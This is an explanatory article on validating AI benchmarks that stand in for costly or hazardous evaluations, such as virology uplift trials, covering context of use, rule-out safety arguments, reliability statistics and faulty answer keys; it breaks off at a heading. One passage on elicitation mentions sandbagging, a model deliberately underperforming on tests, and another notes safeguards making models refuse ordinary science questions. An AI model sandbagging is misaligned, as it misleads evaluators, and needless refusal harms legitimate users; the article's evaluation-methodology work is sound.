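# Validating benchmarks that stand in for costly or hazardous AI evaluations, and getting regulators to accept them

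## What these benchmarks replace, and the words used to judge them

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Only a slow, expensive or dangerous evaluation can directly answer some questions about a system, such as whether it would help an untrained person make a virus. Developers and public authorities often use a benchmark instead. Such a benchmark is called a substitute benchmark, and the evaluation it replaces is the target evaluation. Validating the benchmark means showing that the substitution is justified for a stated purpose.

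The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a well-known example. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, the full set has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Early in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties, according to a February 2026 post by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

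Biosecurity specialists, however, want to know whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that he or she could not otherwise do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The group with AI did not complete the core of the work significantly more often, which surprised many experts who had seen the benchmark scores.

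### The evaluations that benchmarks replace

This kind of experiment is a human uplift trial, which randomly gives some people access to an AI system and compares their performance with that of people without it. The word "uplift" can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI uses the term at all, it has meant a change in performance between two versions of a model, with no human participants. The word also implies improvement, although a trial may find no improvement or may find harm.

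The virology trial shows where the time and money go. Hong and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval and a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four grades of containment. They calculated beforehand that they would need about 75 people in each group, and they paid participants by the hour for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They handed out laptops that blocked either all AI tools or all but the permitted ones. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff who judged the results could not tell which group had produced them. The trial also involved some hazard, because participants learned hands-on skills that could be used for harm, with the help of models whose safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) were off. The researchers limited the risk by having participants produce adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use routinely and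 is not known to cause disease.

Other fields run into similar trouble. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. The people whose behaviour matters most, such as would-be attackers, do not sign up for experiments. Professionals are expensive, so one researcher studying legal work recruited law students instead of practising lawyers. Interviewees also complained that the AI could change while they were studying it. One noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to carry out, but the researcher could no longer access the earlier version.

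In red-teaming, people, often specialists in the relevant field, try to make the system fail or to get forbidden help from it. This is cheaper to set up than a trial, but the specialists' time is still expensive, and the findings depend on who takes part. If a red-teamer extracts a workable recipe for a weapon, the transcript is itself a hazard and somebody has to guard it. As Paskov and colleagues point out, red-teaming also often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably, so even a long and costly exercise may not produce a number to check a benchmark against.

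Evaluating agents is expensive mainly because they take a long time to run. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it act over many steps. Its harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits that evaluators run it with. An agent may take hours to attempt a task that would take a skilled person days, and evaluators need many attempts because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. For some tasks, a person must then inspect the work. An agent with network access could also do damage outside the test, so evaluators have to build a closed environment and monitor it.

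A company can also test a new system on live users by giving it to some customers and comparing them with the rest. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that companies release many products in stages anyway, so a comparison group would cost them little. But the results arrive after release, and the people in the test bear whatever risk the company wanted to measure. Users also talk to one another and pick up other AI tools, which makes the two groups less distinct.

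All four are also stand-ins to some degree. The virology trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the workflow into separate tasks. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues made the general point that researchers can study misuse only by narrowing it to a particular pathway, and that finding no uplift on that pathway does not rule out uplift on others. A benchmark that matched the trial perfectly would have the same gaps.

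### Reliability, relevance and the rest of the vocabulary

Substitutes are usually judged on their "reliability" and "relevance", two terms from toxicology. In that field, the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) sets out how to validate new tests of chemical hazard, many of which are meant to spare laboratory animals. It builds on principles agreed at a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, and a revision now under way should be complete in 2027, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a congress programme of the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro (ESTIV).

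Reliability is the extent to which a test gives the same result when the same team or a different one repeats it. The OECD's definition assumes that everyone follows the same standardised protocol. For an AI benchmark, the protocol has to include the harness, because running a model with a search tool is a different test from running it without one.

Relevance is how well a benchmark's result predicts, for a stated purpose, the result the target evaluation would have given. The written part of a driving test can be very reliable, in that a candidate who knows the rules will pass every time, but it is a poor measure of whether the candidate can park. The OECD counts a test's limitations as part of its relevance, so whoever proposes a test has to state them.

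Relevance is distinct from construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the capability it is named after. The VCT may have good construct validity as a measure of practical virology knowledge and still be a poor guide to what novices achieve at the bench. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason is that the questions use experts' technical language, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

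A reference standard is the measurement that people treat as correct when checking a benchmark. For example, doctors can check a home pregnancy test against a laboratory blood test. The blood test can also be wrong, but the parties have agreed to rely on it. The OECD similarly describes reference data as "an agreed-upon set of values". For the VCT, the natural candidate is the laboratory trial. METR warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. Of those with AI access, 40% never uploaded an image to it. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full capability during a test, and weak elicitation can make the reference standard inaccurate as easily as the benchmark.

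A benchmark's context of use is the decision, the class of AI systems and the conditions for which someone claims it is valid. Validity depends on use in the same way for a thermometer that is five degrees off, which is accurate enough for roasting meat but not for checking a child's fever. The term comes from medical regulation. The FDA, the US regulator of food, drugs and medical devices, qualifies measuring tools only "within a specified context of use", and the glossary definition that the Digital Medicine Society reproduces requires a full and clear statement of how the tool is to be used and why. Toxicologists have since adopted the term, and the National Toxicology Program (2025), summarising a 2024 US interagency report, lists it among the key concepts for gaining confidence in a new method. The OECD had already made the underlying point in 2005, that a test method is never valid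 in an absolute sense.

Regulatory acceptance is an authority's agreement that results from a given test can count as evidence that a given legal duty has been met. It is a separate step from validation. In most countries, for example, a market trader may sell by weight only with a scale of an approved type, even if a kitchen scale is just as accurate. Under the OECD's definitions, a method is "validated" once people have studied it well enough to know its reliability and relevance, even if the study shows that it is not good enough for the proposed purpose.

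### Whether benchmarks are in fact cheap

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as tools that AI companies see as comparatively quick and inexpensive and may run regularly while developing a model. That is a fair description of running a benchmark, but building one can be expensive. METR puts the cost of the virology trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research tasks. The comparison is rough, because one of the three figures is an estimate and the post's author helped to run the trial and wants to see more of them. Still, it suggests that price alone does not put a trial out of reach.

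Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run it on each new model within days and at little extra cost. METR reports that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, and four people worked on it for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. Participants were allowed to switch to two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, when they appeared in August 2025. This kept the trial up to date, but it means the result applies to a changing mixture of models rather than to any single one.

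Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap while the participants are still there, and expensive once they have gone home, which is the usual situation when a new model comes out. This timing probably explains why METR and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues describe the cost differently. METR calls testing one more model straightforward because most of a trial's costs are fixed. The interviewee said that a reviewer's request to try another model would have meant recruiting a whole new group of participants.

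Saturation reduces the benchmark's advantage. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. For safety purposes, it can become less useful well before that. Companies had relied on AI scoring below experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks. This is rule-out use, which means concluding from a low score that a system lacks a capability, so that nobody needs to run the target evaluation. Once models outscore the experts, companies can no longer draw that conclusion, even if the models still get a quarter of the questions wrong. METR says that most benchmarks seem to be beaten within months, and that this makes the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials more alike. Suppose a benchmark that cost $2.9 million to build gives clear negative answers for six months, a figure chosen only for illustration. A year of clear answers would then cost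 $5.8 million, while two trials a year at the price of the first would cost $3.8 million. The old benchmark keeps some value because it can still rule out small models that score far below the experts.

METR proposes using both. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every model, and a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, would check whether the benchmarks can still be trusted. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad trial result. If it has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back.

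### Substitutes and progress trackers

Developers use most benchmarks to compare models, follow progress and find weaknesses, not to replace another evaluation. For these purposes, it is enough that better models tend to score higher, and a slightly wrong ranking does little harm. Hong and colleagues used the VCT this way when they chose models for their participants partly by VCT score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* limits its claims to the text questions, the only ones its developer ran, and states that the VCT measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

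The same score becomes a substitute when someone relies on it to skip the target evaluation. It then needs a stated context of use, a threshold, and evidence linking benchmark results to results on the target evaluation. People can move from one use to the other without noticing. Hong and colleagues observe that the VCT and LAB-Bench were designed to test factual knowledge and short tasks, yet readers often treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices. One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask what the developer would have done if the score had been different. If a higher score would have led to a laboratory trial, the benchmark was standing in for one.

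AI developers could also borrow the OECD glossary's distinction between replacement and substitute tests. A "replacement test" gives equal or better protection than the accepted test in all situations, whereas a "substitute test" may take its place in some situations but not in others. The VCT could be at most a substitute, since written questions can't test hands-on skills. The glossary also describes screening tests, which are quick methods for sorting chemicals. A positive result may be enough to put a substance in the highest hazard category, but a negative one is usually not enough to call it safe. Using an AI benchmark to rule out a hazard relies on the negative result, for which toxicologists normally ask for more evidence.

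## Fixing the decision the benchmark must support

Validity depends on the context of use, so developers need to decide what a benchmark is for before they try to validate it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who made this point about psychological tests in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

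A benchmark's validity depends on the population as well as the use. *Uplifting Human Decision Making in AI Evaluation by Automating Benchmark Validity Analysis* examines what happens when benchmarks written mainly in English-speaking, Western countries are applied elsewhere. It assesses 24 combinations of a benchmark, a use and a population, because questions that suit one country may miss the problems of another.

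### The uses and their costly errors

When a developer uses a low score to rule a capability out, the worse error is clearing a dangerous model, because nobody then runs the evaluation that would have found the problem. Flagging a harmless model leads to an unnecessary trial and perhaps a delayed release. The errors also affect different people. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, an essay on why people disagree about benchmarks, argues that a team that misreads a score during development usually bears the consequences itself, whereas the people harmed when an unready system passes a final check had no part in the measurement.

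Ruling a capability in means treating a high score as proof that the model has it, and acting without a trial, for example by adding safeguards. The main risk is a false alarm. METR notes that safeguards can make a model refuse ordinary scientific questions. If that happened after a false alarm, biologists would lose a useful tool with no safety benefit. An unnecessary filter on a narrow set of virology questions does little harm, but needlessly withholding the whole model does a lot.

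A benchmark can also help to choose which models get the full evaluation. Suppose a developer has ten models and money for two trials. If the benchmark ranks the most dangerous model third, that model won't get a trial, whereas swapping the eighth and ninth models makes no difference. The developer can still catch the mistake later, as long as it treats the eight models without trials as untested. If it releases them as though they had passed, it has used the benchmark to rule out danger, probably without good enough evidence.

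Ranking models to follow research progress is the easiest use for a benchmark to support. Koyejo compares it to reading a compass and cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their order hardly changed. A drop like that is a bigger problem when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a model that scored 70% on familiar questions could score 58% on new ones and fall below it while keeping its place in the ranking. The ranking can also become unreliable, for instance when developers have trained some models for the test task much more than others.

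The last use is approving a change to a product, which Schultzberg (2026) analyses in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* For example, a company might rewrite its chatbot's instructions and run a benchmark on the old and new versions. It can then release the change, drop it, or compare the two versions on live users in an A/B test. The company makes an error if it releases a change that doesn't improve the outcome it cares about, or drops one that would have. The second error is easy to overlook because nobody measures the lost benefit. Schultzberg proposes that the company set a limit on the probability of each error and run an A/B test on every change that it can't settle within those limits.

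A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first. A regulator, as Koyejo points out, often has to demand evidence before anyone uses the system, and the companies it regulates will work towards whatever threshold it writes into the rules.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Once the decision is clear, the next step is to state the claim that would justify it. Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly (such as accuracy on a particular set of exam questions), or a construct, which they can't (such as scientific reasoning). They then ask whether the benchmark measures what the claim is about or something else. The further the claim is from what the benchmark measures, the more evidence it needs.

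Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer claiming only that its model answers such questions accurately would have to show that GPQA covers the three subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings. To claim that the model would also do well in a PhD qualifying exam, the developer would need evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim that the model can reason in general would be even harder to support. The developer would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and do not simply reflect memorised facts.

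The important claim for a substitute benchmark is usually about an outcome people can measure, such as whether novices succeed in a laboratory. The developer therefore needs evidence that benchmark scores predict that outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues, following earlier work in educational testing, accept that a test may be valid for a practical use even when experts disagree about which ability it measures, provided it predicts the outcome reliably.

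Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which people claim a benchmark is valid. The table applies them to a company whose AI agent answers customers' questions and whose benchmark uses a second AI model to grade the replies.

| Level | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|
| Single output | The automated grader agrees with human reviewers about individual replies |
| Across systems | The benchmark ranks different AI models in the same order as people do |
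| Within a trial | In one experiment, the score recorded for each customer fully accounts for the effect of a change on that customer |
| Across interventions | Over many past changes, those that raised the score more also solved more customers' problems |

Deciding to release a change on its score alone requires evidence that, across interventions, effects on the score predict effects on the real outcome. Schultzberg calls this property trial-level surrogacy, and estimating it from past experiments is a separate statistical problem. Suppose the grader agrees with human reviewers about every reply. The company changes the agent's instructions to make its replies more complete and accurate, and the scores rise. But customers find the new replies too long, give up and phone the helpline, so the change is harmful even though the grader scored each reply correctly.

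A less obvious problem is that a score can look reliable within every trial and still not predict whether a change will help. In an example that Schultzberg constructs for a proof, half of all changes raise the average score by one point and half raise it by two. Either kind is equally likely to improve or worsen the real outcome by one point. Within each trial, once a researcher knows a customer's score, knowing which version the customer used doesn't help predict the outcome. But higher scores go with better outcomes in some trials and worse ones in others, so a company that sees a two-point rise learns nothing about whether its next change will help. Schultzberg also constructs the opposite case, in which the gain in score always equals the gain in outcome, even though in every trial the version still helps predict the outcome once the score is known.

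A weak model and a strong one differ in almost every respect, so a benchmark may rank them correctly and still be useless for judging a small change to one of them.

The same reasoning applies to laboratory trials if each model that novices receive counts as one intervention. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides roughly one data point, which doesn't isolate the effect of any one model because participants used a mixture of models. To show that VCT scores predict how much a model helps novices, researchers would need trials of several models with different scores.

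### The rule-out argument

When developers use a benchmark to rule out dangerous capabilities, it can clear a dangerous model. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a benchmark flags some of the 100 for a full evaluation and clears the rest. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags, is 95%, and its specificity, the share of harmless models it clears, is 60%. It therefore clears 48 of the 80 harmless models and one of the 20 dangerous ones. Of the 49 models that skip the full evaluation, one is dangerous, or 2%. If the developer instead chose at random which models to skip, on average 20% of those models would be dangerous.

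If sensitivity falls to 80%, the benchmark clears 52 models, four of which (7.7%) are dangerous. The developer saves three more evaluations than before, all of them on dangerous models. Raising specificity would save evaluations without clearing more dangerous models.

The error rate among cleared models also depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous. Suppose models improve until 60 of the 100 are dangerous, and the benchmark still has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity. It now clears 27 models, of which three (11%) are dangerous. A developer who validated the benchmark on an earlier generation of models could miss this change.

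For a single model, developers usually make the case as an argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability that it does not show in evaluations. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

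1. To help someone cause the harm, a model must be able to do a certain task.
2. This model fails the task.
3. The testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.
4. Therefore the model lacks the capability needed to help cause the harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. The imagined attacker has little technical skill and wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. These tasks are adequate only if a model that fails them would also be no help in a real attack.

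That is difficult to show, because a real attacker may find a route the testers didn't consider. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore adds the premise that the task designers are about as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly, and suggest having outsiders check the choice.

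Developers sometimes need only a weaker premise, that the test is easier than the harmful activity. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Answering them is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below the 60% that science undergraduates achieve would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. This premise can also fail if the model does badly because it cannot interpret the photographs in the questions, since a user in the laboratory could describe the problem to it in words.

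The threshold at which a model fails should depend on what people can do without its help. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to find out how well an unskilled person and a cybersecurity apprentice would each do on the tasks with only an internet search. Their argument holds only if the model cannot raise the unskilled person to the apprentice's level. Experiments are the best way to set these baselines, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

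The premise about elicitation effort can fail in two ways. First, testers may not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues recommend several rounds of improving the prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of the task) until more work brings little gain. Second, a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning also offers some protection against this, but not if the training examples are poor. A state-backed attacker may have better examples than the testers, so Goemans and colleagues advise setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin.

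The model must also remain unable to do the task after release. *Safety Cases* lists this as a separate premise because a model may learn, or people may modify it, while it is in use. The premise is especially hard to support when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model with methods developed after testing ended.

### Why high scores prove little, and what happened in biology

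A high score on a necessary task removes one reason for thinking that a model is harmless, but it doesn't show that the user could complete all the other steps. Similarly, a driver has to be able to reach the pedals, but someone who can reach them may not know how to drive. In the version of the invented example with 20 dangerous models and 95% sensitivity, the benchmark flags 51 models, of which 19 are dangerous, so a flagged model is more likely to be harmless than not.

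Failure on a dangerous capability test suggests that a model is safe, but success does not settle whether it is dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality" and predicts that laboratory tests will have the same problem. Even if AI helped people with wet-lab tasks, some experts could still reasonably deny that it can teach a layperson to make a biological weapon.

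This hardly mattered while scores were low. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. Once the strongest models outscored experts, companies could no longer assume that these models, the ones they most need to assess, would fail the task. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed that high scores did not establish that the models were unsafe either.

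Companies then had to decide what to do without a clear answer either way. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards, because the evaluations made the risk plausible. Taking precautions in response to a high score is defensible, provided nobody presents them as proof of danger.

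Another response is to test for a more demanding capability. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It now focuses on assessing whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. Low scores on sufficiently hard tasks can again support a rule-out argument, but only for this new claim and only until models pass those tasks too. According to a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card headed *Section 2*, Anthropic has also put less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on overall assessments of risk.

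SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that benchmarks provide better evidence than reasoning from first principles, cost much less than laboratory studies and can help rule out capabilities.

### A template for the context of use

A developer can avoid much of this confusion by writing down the context of use before running the benchmark. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues already includes several of the necessary details, such as the type of attacker, the score ranges that would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer chose those ranges before or after seeing the results. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still meet it in full. Salaudeen and colleagues add that the people affected by a decision should agree beforehand how much risk they will accept, and that claims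 with more serious consequences need stronger evidence and independent replication.

The template below combines these suggestions with the premises of the rule-out argument. The example is invented, but its attacker and 60% threshold come from illustrations by McCaslin and colleagues.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and who makes it | The developer's safety team decides whether a new model needs a laboratory trial before release |
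| The harm, the attacker and the attacker's means | A small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen |
| The target evaluation | An eight-week laboratory trial with novices |
| The AI systems covered | Chat models whose weights the developer keeps private; agents that control laboratory equipment are outside the scope |
| The test conditions | Safety filters off, web search on, and fine-tuning on similar questions until scores stop rising |
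| What follows from each score | Below 60%, the model skips the trial; at 60% or above, it goes to trial, and nobody treats the score as proof of danger |
| The basis for the threshold | The average score of science undergraduates, which the developer fixed before testing |
| The costly error and the accepted rate | Clearing a dangerous model, whose cost falls on the public; at most 2% of cleared models |
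| The evidence linking the score to the target evaluation | Results for earlier models that went through both, with their number and range of scores |
| Known gaps | No questions about acquiring materials; about 30% of questions concern techniques that an attacker probably would not need |
| When the statement lapses | After six months, or sooner if a new elicitation method raises scores noticeably |

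The accepted error rate will probably be the hardest entry to support. Even if laboratory trials never made a mistake, a developer would need to test about 150 models cleared by the benchmark, and find none of them dangerous, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%. No developer is likely to run trials on that many models. An honest statement would therefore give the number of models that have gone through both the benchmark and the laboratory trials, and the extent to which the 2% rests on expert judgement.

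## Testing reliability

A threshold such as 60% is useful only if a model that scores 58% would also fall below it when tested on another day, with a different set of similar questions, or by another team. Testing reliability means estimating how much the score would change in each case. It comes before testing relevance, because a score that varies by ten points by chance cannot closely predict the result of a laboratory trial.

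Few benchmark developers report such estimates. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They started with 46,114 articles, searched the titles and abstracts for keywords, screened the remainder with a language model and had 29 specialists read what was left. When two specialists reviewed the same article, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16% is therefore approximate, but only a large error would change the conclusion that few developers report these estimates.

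### Repeated runs

A language model's output is partly random, so its score varies from run to run. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. One cause is the way providers process users' requests in batches.

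Evaluators can check reliability by running every question several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models, with more than 500 benchmark runs, in which agents attempted each task five times. The same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions.

An average score hides this inconsistency, which can matter a great deal when a developer uses a benchmark to rule out danger. Suppose two models both average 10% on a set of hacking tasks. The first always solves the same tenth of the tasks and fails the rest. The second has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at any task. An attacker who tried each task 20 times would gain nothing from the extra attempts with the first model, but would succeed at least once on about 88% of the tasks with the second. This helps only if the attacker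 can tell which attempts worked.

Evaluators who run each task once cannot tell these two models apart. They should therefore report both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts. If that chance is much higher than the average, a low average is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The problem persists in newer models. Researchers at Princeton University compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures improved only marginally.

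### The choice of questions

Even a model that always gave the same answers would get a different score on a different set of questions. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, it is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 70% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 63.6% to 76.4%.

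However, questions are often not independent. A benchmark might include five questions about the same failed experiment, and a model that misunderstands the experiment may get all five wrong. To allow for this, evaluators multiply the square of the standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. The correlation is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets every question in a group right or every one wrong. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, which raises the standard error to 4.8 points and widens the interval to between 60.6% and 79.4%. The 200 questions carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the developers would need 440 questions in such groups to bring the standard error back to 3.2 points.

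Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 75% and skips the laboratory trial for any model that scores below it. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 75% would score 70% or less about 6% of the time on independent questions and about 14% of the time on grouped ones. To be 95% confident that the true accuracy is below 75%, the developer would need a score of about 69.5% or lower on independent questions, or 66.5% or lower on grouped ones. For rule-out use, comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval is safer than comparing it with the score itself.

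Evaluators can check for this problem by calculating the standard error with and without grouping related items. If the grouped figure is much larger, the benchmark is effectively smaller than it looks.

All these calculations treat the questions as a fair sample of the subject, which they may not be. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks drew their questions only from readily available data, and that 17.1% used any random sampling. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers. A standard error doesn't measure this bias. Evaluators can look for it by recalculating the score without each source or topic in turn and checking whether the result depends heavily on one of them.

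### These questions, or all questions like them

A score of 70% can describe either a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, called benchmark accuracy, or its performance on all potential questions similar to those, called generalized accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, published as AI 800-3.

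The table shows why the difference matters, using the example of a model that scores 70% on 200 independent questions. The example uses invented proportions, with five-sevenths of the variation in results arising because some questions are harder for the model than others, and two-sevenths because the model answers the same question inconsistently.

| Runs of each question | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for all such questions |
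|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.7 points |

Ten runs remove most of the uncertainty about results on these 200 questions but hardly reduce the uncertainty about the wider population of questions. The evaluator needs more questions to reduce that.

Attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions, so a rule-out decision normally depends on generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for a team checking whether it has reproduced someone else's result on the same questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also warns about the common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy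 but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues propose analysing results with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is well established in other fields. In a simple version, the chance *p* that an AI system answers a question correctly depends on the system's capability and the question's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = capability − difficulty

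A system with a capability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, so evaluators can estimate generalized accuracy by averaging *p*, the chance of a correct answer, over that population.

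Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA's science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but its confidence intervals were narrower.

The method also showed where the variation came from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore do better to add questions to the table task and repeat the questions in the logic task.

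On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI systems. NIST suggests that people and AI may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, a developer has to judge difficulty from a model's results, because questions labelled "expert" may not be hard for it.

The extra precision requires extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Evaluators can test some of these against the data. If a model falls below the threshold under a GLMM but not under a simple average, the developer should probably treat it as a borderline case. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses a related Bayesian method to estimate capabilities from variable outputs and quantify the uncertainty.

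### Faulty questions

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

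That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The share among the remaining problems may be much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited the problems where it was most likely to find this fault. Auditing only the problems that models fail also misses the opposite fault, a test that accepts a wrong solution. To estimate how common both faults are, evaluators need to audit a random sample of all the problems, including those that models appear to solve correctly.

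Marking correct answers wrong is particularly dangerous in rule-out use because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose the answer key is wrong for a tenth of a benchmark's questions, and a model gets no credit for those but answers 65% of the rest correctly. It scores 58.5%. If models that score below 60% skip the laboratory trial, this one skips it because of errors in the key.

A question that the strongest models all get wrong is often a sign of a flawed question, especially if weaker models get it right. The difficulty estimates from a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can help find such questions. Experts should then solve them without seeing the answer key. If the experts disagree with the key or with each other, the evaluator should correct or drop the question and recalculate earlier models' scores with the same change.

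Faulty questions can distort some measures more than they distort accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. Researchers at Princeton University studied whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. When they used only a verified subset of tasks without the known grading errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

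### The grader

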